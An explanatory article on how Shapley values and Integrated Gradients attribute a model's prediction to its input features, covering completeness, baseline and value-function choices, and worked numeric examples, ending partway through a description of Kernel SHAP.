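# Shapley values and Integrated Gradients: how two additive explanations of a model's prediction are related

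## The attribution problem and the additive explanation model

A machine-learning model makes a prediction from an input made up of features, such as the age and income of a loan applicant, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or the words of a sentence. A feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving each feature a number, its share of the output. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients (IG) are two common ways to calculate these numbers. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output when it joins the features already present, averaged over all orders in which the features could join. IG moves the whole input along a straight line from a reference point to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

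Both methods have their roots in economics. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended it to games with a continuum of players, and economists later used the extended rule to share costs that depend on continuous quantities. The two main machine learning papers appeared in 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified several earlier uses of the Shapley value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients and noted that it corresponds to Aumann and Shapley's cost-sharing rule.

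### A difference to divide

An attribution divides the difference between two outputs of a function among its variables. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) states the general problem: the variables move from initial to final values, the function's output changes as a result, and each variable has to receive a share of the change. When the function is a prediction model f, the final values are the input to explain. The initial values are the baseline, a reference input whose values stand for absent features, often all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the need for a baseline by noting that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For an image classifier, they use a black image as the baseline, to represent the absence of anything to see.

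Attributions are complete if they account for the whole difference:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φn = f(input) − f(baseline)

Here φi is the attribution of feature i. The same property is called efficiency in game theory, budget balance in the cost-sharing literature, and summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. It matters most where people use the model's output as a quantity. For example, if a model sets an insurance premium, a customer can reasonably expect the items in the explanation to add up.

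The definition requires a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define completeness relative to one particular baseline and show that completeness without any baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any influence, so each should receive zero, yet without a baseline the attributions would have to add up to 5. They also argue that even with a baseline, completeness is too restrictive when combined with the rule that a feature without influence receives nothing, and their own framework drops completeness. Most of the literature keeps it, and both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy it.

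Two small models make the problem concrete:

- Model A: f = 1 + 2x1 − x2 + 4x1x3
- Model B: f = 1 + 2x1 − x2 + 4x1x3²

The input to explain is (3, 2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Both models output 1 + 6 − 2 + 12 = 17 at the input and 1 at the baseline, which leaves a difference of 16 to divide among the three features. The models differ only in the exponent on x3, which has no effect when x3 is 0 or 1 but does at values in between. For example, when x1 = 3 and x3 = 0.5, the last term is 6 in Model A and 3 in Model B.

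### Why the gradient alone does not suffice

The gradient of a model at a point gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. An attribution instead measures how much each feature contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that together will be worth 1.05x1 + 10x2 in ten years, where x1 and x2 are the amounts invested. The rates are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. Multiplying each rate by the amount invested gives these contributions, and this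 method is sufficient for a linear model with a zero baseline.

For other models, multiplying each input's change by its rate can give shares that do not add up to the total change. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is the product of quantity, unit price and exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the rate at which spending changes with that input, taken at the final values, gives shares of 18, 82.5 and 30. These add up to 130.5, about 1.5 times the actual change.

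Model A behaves in the same way. Its gradient at (3, 2, 1) is (6, −1, 12), and multiplying by the feature values gives 18, −2 and 12, which total 28 instead of the correct 16. The surplus of 12 arises because the term 4x1x3 is counted in full under both x1 and x3. In Model B, the products are 18, −2 and 24, which total 40, because the square causes the joint term to be counted three times. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives similar products for the function x1 + x1x2² with a zero baseline, where the joint term likewise appears once under x1 and twice under x2.

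Taking the gradient at the baseline instead does not fix this. In both models the gradient there is (2, −1, 0), so the products are 6, −2 and 0, and the joint term is left out. According to Sun and Sundararajan, no systematic choice of a single point works in general. Integrating the gradient along an entire path from the baseline to the input restores completeness, and Integrated Gradients does this along the straight line.

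### The additive explanation model

Lundberg and Lee approached the subject from another side. They treat an explanation of a complicated model as a model in its own right, simpler than the original and meant to approximate it around one input. An additive feature attribution method, in their definition, is one whose explanation model has the form

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi zi

where each zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ0 is the starting value, and φi is what the presence of feature i contributes.

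The variables of g are binary, whereas f needs real feature values, so a mapping specific to each input converts one to the other. With a zero baseline and the input (3, 2, 1), the binary vector (1, 0, 1) maps to (3, 0, 1), because features 1 and 3 keep their actual values and feature 2 takes its baseline value. Three binary variables give eight such inputs, which form the corners of a box with the baseline and the original input at opposite corners. Different kinds of data need different mappings. In LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, a zero for a word sets that word's count to zero, and a zero for an image patch replaces the patch with an average of neighbouring pixels.

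The class had six members in the 2017 paper:

- LIME, which finds the φi by a weighted linear regression on the model's outputs for altered versions of the input.
- DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the network's output and its output at a reference input backwards through the layers to the features.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also works backwards through the layers and which Lundberg and Lee treat as DeepLIFT with all reference activations at zero.
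- Shapley regression values, which require retraining the model on every subset of the features.
- Shapley sampling values, which avoid the retraining by averaging over training data and approximate the Shapley formula by sampling.
- Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling scheme.

Integrated Gradients was not among them, but it fits the form because it satisfies completeness. At every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the gradient in that feature times the feature's total change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate along the line gives f(input) − f(baseline), and feature i's part of the total is its IG attribution. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the same derivation in finance,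 dividing the difference between two forecast runs among the inputs that changed.

The last step is to set φ0 = f(baseline) and use the IG attributions as the φi. Then g equals f(baseline) when all switches are off and f(input) when all are on, because the attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. Lundberg and Lee included DeepLIFT in the class in the same way, with φ0 as the output at the reference input. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list Integrated Gradients with LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as methods that have this kind of explanation model but differ in how they compute its coefficients.

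### How little a shared form proves

The definition of an additive feature attribution method is easy to satisfy. It does not require the explanation's terms to sum to the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee state that requirement as a separate property, local accuracy, which LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee.

Requiring the right sum gives only one equation, but Models A and B each have three attributions to determine. With φ0 = 1, the attributions (16, 0, 0), (0, 0, 16) and (100, −50, −34) all satisfy the equation. Each gives a valid additive explanation model that agrees with f at the baseline and at the input, even though the third is absurd.

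Requiring g to match f at the other six corners too cannot narrow the choice for Model A, because no set of numbers meets that requirement. The output of 7 at (3, 0, 0) would require φ1 = 6, and the output of 1 at (0, 0, 1) would require φ3 = 0. But the output at (3, 0, 1) is 19, which would require φ1 + φ3 = 18. Ancona and colleagues proved a related result for Integrated Gradients and four other methods. A model must behave linearly for the attributions of every subset of features to add up to the change in output when that subset is removed. When a model does not behave linearly, one number per feature is too few to represent how the features act together, so each method is a compromise.

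The Shapley value is one of infinitely many such compromises. Lundberg and Lee's theorem singles it out within the class only by adding requirements beyond the additive form. Integrated Gradients can be written with the same g, but that does not make its attributions Shapley values. Shapley values can themselves differ for the same prediction, because users must first decide what the model outputs when features are absent. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a prediction give very different results. They describe Integrated Gradients as an extension of the Shapley value to the continuous setting.

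An example using data on Titanic passengers shows how much explanations with the same total can differ. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict who survived. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 0.964 probability of survival. Gosiewska and Biecek explained this prediction with LIME, with SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values) and twice with Break Down, which adds the features one at a time in a chosen order. SHAP and Break Down both start from the model's average prediction.

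| Explanation | Age | Sex | Ticket class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Break Down, class before age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Break Down, age before class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The last three rows have the same sum, apart from rounding, but the share of age ranges from 0.27 to 0.81, and the second-class ticket either lowers the boy's chances slightly or raises them by almost half. LIME measures only relative importance, so its lower sum is not an error, but it also reverses the signs of age and sex. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

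### Additive explanations of models that are not additive

The word "additive" has two uses here. An additive model is a prediction model that is a sum of functions of single features, such as 1 + 2x1 − x2 or x1² + 3x2. The functions can be nonlinear, as long as each involves only one feature. Statisticians call these generalized additive models. An additive explanation model is a sum over switches and describes a single prediction. For Model A at (3, 2, 1), an example is g(z) = 1 + 6z1 − 2z2 + 12z3. Model A itself is not additive because it contains an interaction, the term 4x1x3, which depends on two features jointly and cannot be reproduced by any sum of single-feature functions.

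In an additive model, each feature's share of the difference is the change in its own term, regardless of the order in which the features are added. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that Shapley values recover the single-feature functions of a model without interactions. When a model has interactions, Shapley values include them in the numbers for the individual features, and a reader cannot tell from those numbers which part comes from interactions. In the Titanic case, the two Break Down orders give different results because age and ticket class interact. Gosiewska and Biecek conclude that an explanation should report an important interaction separately.

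Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, in their standard form, have no separate term for interactions between features. In Models A and B, the term 2x1 contributes 6 units, which belong to x1, and the term −x2 contributes −2, which belongs to x2. The remaining 12 units come from the interaction between x1 and x3, so a method has to split them between those two features.

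## Choosing the baseline

To split the 12 units that x1 and x3 produce jointly, a method has to compare the actual output with what the model would output if x1 or x3 were absent. But a trained model accepts only complete inputs, so something has to replace an absent feature. The user chooses the replacement before running either method, and this choice can change the attributions even in models for which the two methods agree.

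### Three value functions

For Shapley values, the replacement for absent features is part of the value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in a coalition S are present. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three such value functions. In the formulas, xS denotes the actual values of the features in S, and R denotes the absent features.

- Single baseline: v(S) = f(xS, bR). Every absent feature takes its value from one fixed input b.
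- Average over baselines: v(S) = E[f(xS, BR)]. The absent features take their values from a random row B of a data set, and v(S) is the average output over all such rows.
- Conditional expectation: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. This is the average output over only those data points X that have the same values as the input for the features in S.

Suppose that half the rows of a data set are (0, 0, 0) and the other half are (3, 2, 1), and that only x1 = 3 is present in Model A. With a zero baseline, x2 and x3 become 0 and the output is 7. Averaging over the data set keeps x1 at 3 and takes x2 and x3 from each row. The output is 7 for half the rows and 17 for the other half, so the average is 12. The conditional expectation uses only the rows in which x1 is 3, which are all (3, 2, 1), so it is 17.

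Many papers call the average over baselines "interventional", "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional expectation "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of the input space that real data occupy. A calculation called SHAP may use either rule. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) says that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but in practice approximated it with the average over baselines.

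The average and the conditional expectation are equal when the features are independent, because the values of the present features then carry no information about the absent ones. The average also equals the single-baseline value if the model is linear and the baseline is the mean of every feature, since a linear model's average output equals its output at the average input. All three rules therefore agree for a linear model with independent features and a mean baseline. Outside such cases, they generally give different Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, for any single baseline, some data distribution makes the conditional attributions arbitrarily close to the single-baseline ones, so the difference between the two comes from the choice of distribution.

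The sum of the attributions also depends on how the absent values are sampled. For example, f = x1x2 has an output of 1 at (1, 1). Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common in the data. If the baselines are whole rows, their average output is 0.5, so the attributions have to sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each feature's value comes from a separate random row, the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) also appear. The average output then falls to 0.25, so the attributions have to sum to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

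Integrated Gradients follows a straight line that must start at some point, so it uses either a single baseline or an average of the attributions from many baselines, a variant called expected gradients. Its standard form has no counterpart to the conditional expectation.

### What zero stands for

Many implementations of gradient methods use the all-zeros vector as the baseline, according to Sarpong and Commey. Other common choices are the mean of the data, samples from the training set, and baselines designed for one type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Zero is convenient, but its meaning depends on how the data are encoded.

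In a raw table, zero is an ordinary value. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2, the feature's value is 3, and its mean in the data is 1. A zero baseline gives an attribution of 2 × (3 − 0) = 6, and a mean baseline gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Both are correct. The first is the feature's effect compared with a case where it is zero, and the second is its effect compared with an average case. Averaging over baselines also gives 4, because Chen and colleagues state that the result for a linear model is weight × (value − mean).

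Zero can also have a strong meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement.

Standardising the data changes what a baseline of zero means. Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a standardised value of zero corresponds to the feature's mean. If the standard deviation in the example above is 0.5, the value 3 becomes 4 and the equivalent weight becomes 1, so the attribution is 4. A baseline of zeros therefore gives an attribution of 6 on the raw data and 4 on the standardised data, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

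Changing a feature's units can also change its attribution if the baseline isn't converted too. Let f = 0.5 × temperature in degrees Celsius, and explain the output at 20 °C. With a baseline of 0 °C, the attribution is 10. Converting the data to Fahrenheit but keeping the number zero as the baseline moves the baseline to 0 °F, or about −17.8 °C, and raises the attribution to about 18.9. Sundararajan and Najmi list as a desirable property that a change of units should leave attributions unchanged. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both have this property, but only if the baseline is converted along with the feature, so that 0 °C becomes 32 °F.

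For images, an all-zero input is usually black if the network receives raw pixel intensities. If preprocessing standardises the pixels, an all-zero input is a uniform image in the average colour, or the mean image if each pixel has its own mean. Sundararajan and colleagues justify their black baseline for object recognition partly because it is a valid input. They add that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but that black may produce cleaner pictures of edges.

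A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues found that an embedding of all zeros is a good baseline, even though it may not correspond to any word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation experiment, they set every word's embedding to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

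That argument does not necessarily hold for other learned representations. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains models that classify microscope slides of tissue from the embeddings of many small patches. It warns that a zero vector may have an unintended meaning in the embedding space. The mean of the data set is more stable but often favours the most common class. For a slide with a tumour, the method therefore takes its baseline patches from slides without one.

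The same caution applies to a network's internal activations, the numbers its units pass from layer to layer. For a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, zero means the unit is off. But if the unit is active for almost every real input, switching it off creates an unusual state, and its average activation may be a better baseline. Setting many units to zero at once can also produce a combination of activations that no real input would cause.

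### A baseline score near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. Attributions sum to f(input) − f(baseline), so they sum to roughly f(input) when f(baseline) is near zero. A reader can then treat them as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. In Models A and B, the score at the baseline is 1, so the attributions account for 16 of the output's 17 units.

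The advice is to choose a baseline whose output is near zero, and a zero input does not guarantee this. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of x + 1, which equals 1 when x is zero. The advice also suits classifiers better than models that predict a quantity. A score near zero for "elephant" means the model detects little evidence of an elephant, but a forecast of zero degrees is as informative as any other forecast.

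Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, in addition to having a score near zero. An attacker can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

Liu and colleagues add that several baselines can have a score of zero, as with x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. The choice among them makes no difference when there is only one feature, since that feature receives the whole change in output, but it can affect the attributions when there are two. For f = x1 + x2 at (3, 2), the baselines (0, 0) and (5, −5) both have a score of zero, but the first gives attributions of (3, 2) and the second gives (−2, 7).

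### Features that equal their baseline

In Model A, moving the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) changes the attributions from (12, −2, 6) to (12, −1, 0). Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same numbers in both cases. The new attributions sum to 11 because the model outputs 6 at the new baseline.

The attribution of x1 stays at 12, but its parts change. With the zero baseline, x1 receives 6 from its own term, 2x1, and 6 from the interaction, which is half of the interaction's 12. With the baseline of ones, x1 rises from 1 to 3, which adds 4 through its own term and 8 through the interaction. The attribution of x3 falls from 6 to 0 because its actual value, 1, now equals its baseline value.

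Both methods assign zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline, however much the model depends on it. For Shapley values, replacing the feature's baseline value with its actual value leaves the prediction unchanged in every coalition. Integrated Gradients multiplies the feature's average gradient by its change from the baseline, which is zero.

With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always receive an attribution of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which Integrated Gradients does not highlight the black parts of the animal. With a white baseline, the white parts would receive zero instead. In the blood sugar example, a patient with a level of zero would receive an attribution of zero for blood sugar, even though that measurement makes the model predict a high risk.

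The same property can be useful, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age receives no attribution, and the explanation covers only features that the applicant can influence, such as education. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise counts it as an advantage that an explicit baseline makes clear which question the explanation answers.

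A feature that matches the baseline receives zero attribution, and averaging over many baselines reduces this problem but does not always remove it. A pixel that matches one baseline will usually differ from others, so it can still receive credit. In a linear model, however, the averaged attribution is weight × (value − mean baseline value), so a feature at that mean receives zero even though it differs from most of the baselines.

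A single mean baseline may also represent a case that never occurs, even though it averages many real ones. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that such a baseline may be problematic for a model trained only on real states.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The conditional expectation avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi construct an example with two features, x and y, and the model f = y². Almost all the data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers. A very small fraction are (5, 5), the input to explain.

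The average output is close to 2.5, the mean of 1 and 4, and the output at (5, 5) is 25, so there is a difference of about 22.5 to divide. If x joins first, only data points with x = 5 remain. They all have y = 5, so the expected output rises to 25, and y adds nothing when it joins. If y joins first, it receives the 22.5 and x receives nothing. The average over the two orders is 11.25 for each feature, although the model never uses x. Averaging over baselines instead would give x nothing and y the full 22.5.

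Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional expectation gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. They warn that, in a fairness review, such attributions could make a model appear to use a feature its developers had deliberately excluded.

The conditional expectation is also hard to estimate. If every feature value of the input occurs only once in the data, fixing any one feature leaves the input as the only matching data point. Whichever feature joins first then receives the whole difference, so averaged over all orders, the features get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi could reduce the problem by also counting data points with similar values, but the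 attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be.

### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Chen and colleagues call the average over baselines "true to the model", because it credits only features that the model uses, and the conditional expectation "true to the data", because it reflects the correlations among the features. The conditional expectation can therefore credit features that the model does not use, but they do not regard this as an error in itself. The better choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

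In one example, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, but it received credit under the conditional expectation because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using this property to detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features.

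Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them in turn with their mean values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the average over baselines. This was expected because, in a linear model, the averaged attribution is exactly the change in the score from replacing a feature with its mean. Still, the test shows that an applicant who follows the conditional ranking may spend effort on features that the model ignores.

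The second task was to find the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients but simulated the drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional expectation recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those the model had left out. In this task, the researcher uses the model to learn about the disease, not to learn about the model itself.

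*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger case for the conditional expectation. It argues that averaging over baselines splices together parts of different data points and evaluates the model on inputs it wasn't trained to handle. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that happens to output "dog" for pictures with many random black pixels. This quirk can strongly affect the explanation of a real picture of a dog.

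Frye and colleagues measured how often such problems lead to wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 features, in which every outlier broke the usual pattern in the first five, and trained a model that detected all the outliers. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. With the average over baselines, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. With the conditional expectation, the error rate was far lower. The true distribution of the data was known in this experiment, but in most applications it has to be estimated. For those cases they propose training a second model, either to generate plausible values for the absent features or to predict v(S) directly. Errors in the second model then affect the explanation of the first.

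In their other experiment, which reverses the fairness argument, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, yet averaging over baselines gave sex an overall attribution of zero. The conditional expectation gave similar explanations for both networks. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a deliberate version of this manipulation. Models that rely solely on a feature such as racial background behave differently on unrealistic inputs, so their explanations hide the bias.

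Each side is right about a different sense of "using" a feature. The average over baselines shows whether the output changes when only that feature changes, so it suits a reviewer who wants to know whether a lender's formula includes sex. The conditional expectation shows whether the feature's value is informative about the output, including through correlated features, which is what a reviewer needs to know whether the lender's decisions vary with sex. Neither number alone proves or rules out discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them a source of controversy and calculates both on US census data.

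### Tests of image baselines

Researchers have compared baselines most often on images. In January 2020, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reported a comparison on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Besides the black image, its candidates included:

- the image furthest from the input within the permitted pixel range, which avoids the blind spot but contains a great deal of information about the original
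- a blurred copy, which gives little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours
- uniform random noise
- the input with added Gaussian noise
- images from the training set, with the attributions averaged over many of them.

The test removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Another test removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area. In that test, all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than random attributions, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the picture. The article did not name a best baseline.

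Averaging over ordinary background events can give more meaningful attributions in particle physics than a zero baseline, according to the literature review in *FRInGe* (2026). In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead keep a single baseline, typically a black image, and change the path from it to the input so that large structures appear before fine details. They report less noisy attribution maps than existing path-based methods produce.

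Tests that remove pixels are partly circular, because removing a pixel also requires a replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that their ranking changed considerably with the replacement used. It also proved that this can happen even with a linear model, where Integrated Gradients is among the best methods if the test sets pixels to zero, but not if it adds uniform noise to them. Rankings were more stable in the reverse test, which starts with an empty image and restores the important pixels first, but 80 per cent of the score in that test came from images unlike the training data.

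Picard and colleagues also checked whether replacement values remove the information in an image while keeping it realistic. None of the existing values did both. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image was made entirely of replacement values, so the image was not neutral. They propose generating an image for which the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero. This improves the trade-off but ties the baseline to one model.

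Other researchers have stopped using a single baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists methods that average over baselines or optimise them, and says that sampling inspired by Shapley values eliminates the dependence on a baseline. The method of Liu and colleagues uses such sampling but does not quite eliminate the dependence. It builds many baselines by giving some groups of pixels their actual values and the rest a default value, which the user still has to choose. On 500 images, removing the pixels that this method ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest with a zero or mean baseline.

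## Computing Shapley values for one prediction

Once the user has chosen a value function, every coalition S of features has an output v(S), and the user can calculate the Shapley values from these outputs. The examples below replace absent features with a single baseline of zero, so the results are Baseline Shapley values.

### The subset formula and the orders

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

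φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in output when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight. The n features can join in n! orders, and the weight is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

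The formula therefore gives a feature's average contribution over all orders. Calculating this average directly means starting from the baseline in each order, switching the features to their actual values one at a time, and recording how much the output changes at each step.

Model A, f = 1 + 2x1 − x2 + 4x1x3, has eight corners at the input (3, 2, 1):

| Features present | Input to the model | Output v(S) |
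|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| {1} | (3, 0, 0) | 7 |
| {2} | (0, 2, 0) | −1 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2} | (3, 2, 0) | 5 |
| {1, 3} | (3, 0, 1) | 19 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 2, 1) | −1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (3, 2, 1) | 17 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In the order 1, 2, 3, for example, the output goes from 1 to 7, then to 5, then to 17, so features 1, 2 and 3 receive 6, −2 and 12.

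| Order | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | −2 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | −2 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | −2 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 18 | −2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 18 | −2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 18 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 12 | −2 | 6 |

The Shapley values are (12, −2, 6). Every row sums to 16 because the steps always lead from the baseline's output of 1 to the input's output of 17. The averages therefore also sum to 16, which is why Shapley values are complete.

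The subset formula gives the same result. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or has two members and 1/6 when it has one. The marginal contributions of x1 are 6 to the empty coalition, 6 to {2}, 18 to {3} and 18 to {2, 3}, so its Shapley value is 6/3 + 6/6 + 18/6 + 18/3 = 12.

### Models without interactions

In the table of orders, x2 receives −2 in every row. It appears only in the term −x2, so switching it from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 2 whatever values the other features have.

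The same is true of every feature in an additive model, where f is a constant plus f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn). Each marginal contribution of feature i equals the change in its own term, so its Shapley value is

φi = fi(input) − fi(baseline)

The model x1² + 3x2 is a sum of separate terms for each feature, so at the input (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 9 for x1 and 6 for x2. In a linear model, each feature's Shapley value is weight × (value − baseline value), or weight × value with a zero baseline.

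Averaging over baselines replaces fi(baseline) with the average of fi over the data. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee call this shortcut Linear SHAP. The constant φ0 has to be the model's average output for the explanation to add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee give φ0 as the model's intercept, which equals the average output only if the weighted feature means sum to zero. With the conditional expectation, the order in which features are added can matter even in an additive model.

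### How Shapley values split an interaction

Any value function can be written as a sum of separate amounts, one for each coalition. A coalition's amount is the part of the output that appears only when all its members are present, beyond what its smaller coalitions already account for. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call the calculation a Möbius transform. For a pair of features, the dividend is

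m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(none)

In Model A, the pair {1, 3} has a dividend of 19 − 7 − 1 + 1 = 12. The dividends of the single features are 6, −2 and 0, and those of the other two pairs and of all three features together are zero. With the same switches zi as in the additive explanation model, all eight corners follow from

v = 1 + 6z1 − 2z2 + 12z1z3

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members. Consider only the last term. It adds nothing until both x1 and x3 are present, so whichever arrives second receives all 12 units. Each of them arrives second in half of the orders, so each receives 6 on average. In a coalition of k features, each member is the last to arrive in one k-th of the orders and receives one k-th of the dividend. A feature's Shapley value is then the sum of its shares:

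φi = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all coalitions T that contain i

For Model A, this gives 6 + 12/2 = 12 for x1, −2 for x2 and 0 + 12/2 = 6 for x3. The 12 is split equally between x1 and x3, even though x1 is 3 and x3 is 1, because the split depends only on whether each feature is present or absent.

A dividend can also be negative. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. The pair's dividend is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Each symptom gets half of this, so its Shapley value is 5 − 4 = 1. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms, and 52 people to divide a prize among three men in a similar problem. They report that people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But two short stories are limited evidence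 for what people would want from an explanation of a model with many features.

The size of a dividend depends on both the model and the baseline. If the baseline of x1 in Model A is 1 instead of 0, switching on x3 alone raises the term 4x1x3 from 0 to 4. Only the remaining 8 units require both features to change. The Shapley values become (8, −2, 8).

Model B, f = 1 + 2x1 − x2 + 4x1x3², has the same Shapley values as Model A, (12, −2, 6), at the original baseline because squaring x3 doesn't change the output at any of the eight corners. Baseline Shapley depends only on the outputs at the corners, so any two models that agree there have the same attributions, however much they differ in between.

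### Kernel SHAP

The same numbers also come from a regression. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, fits the additive explanation model g to the outputs at the corners. It chooses φ0, φ1, …, φn to make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − g(S) ]², where g(S) = φ0 + the sum of φi over the features in S

The weight of a coalition is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

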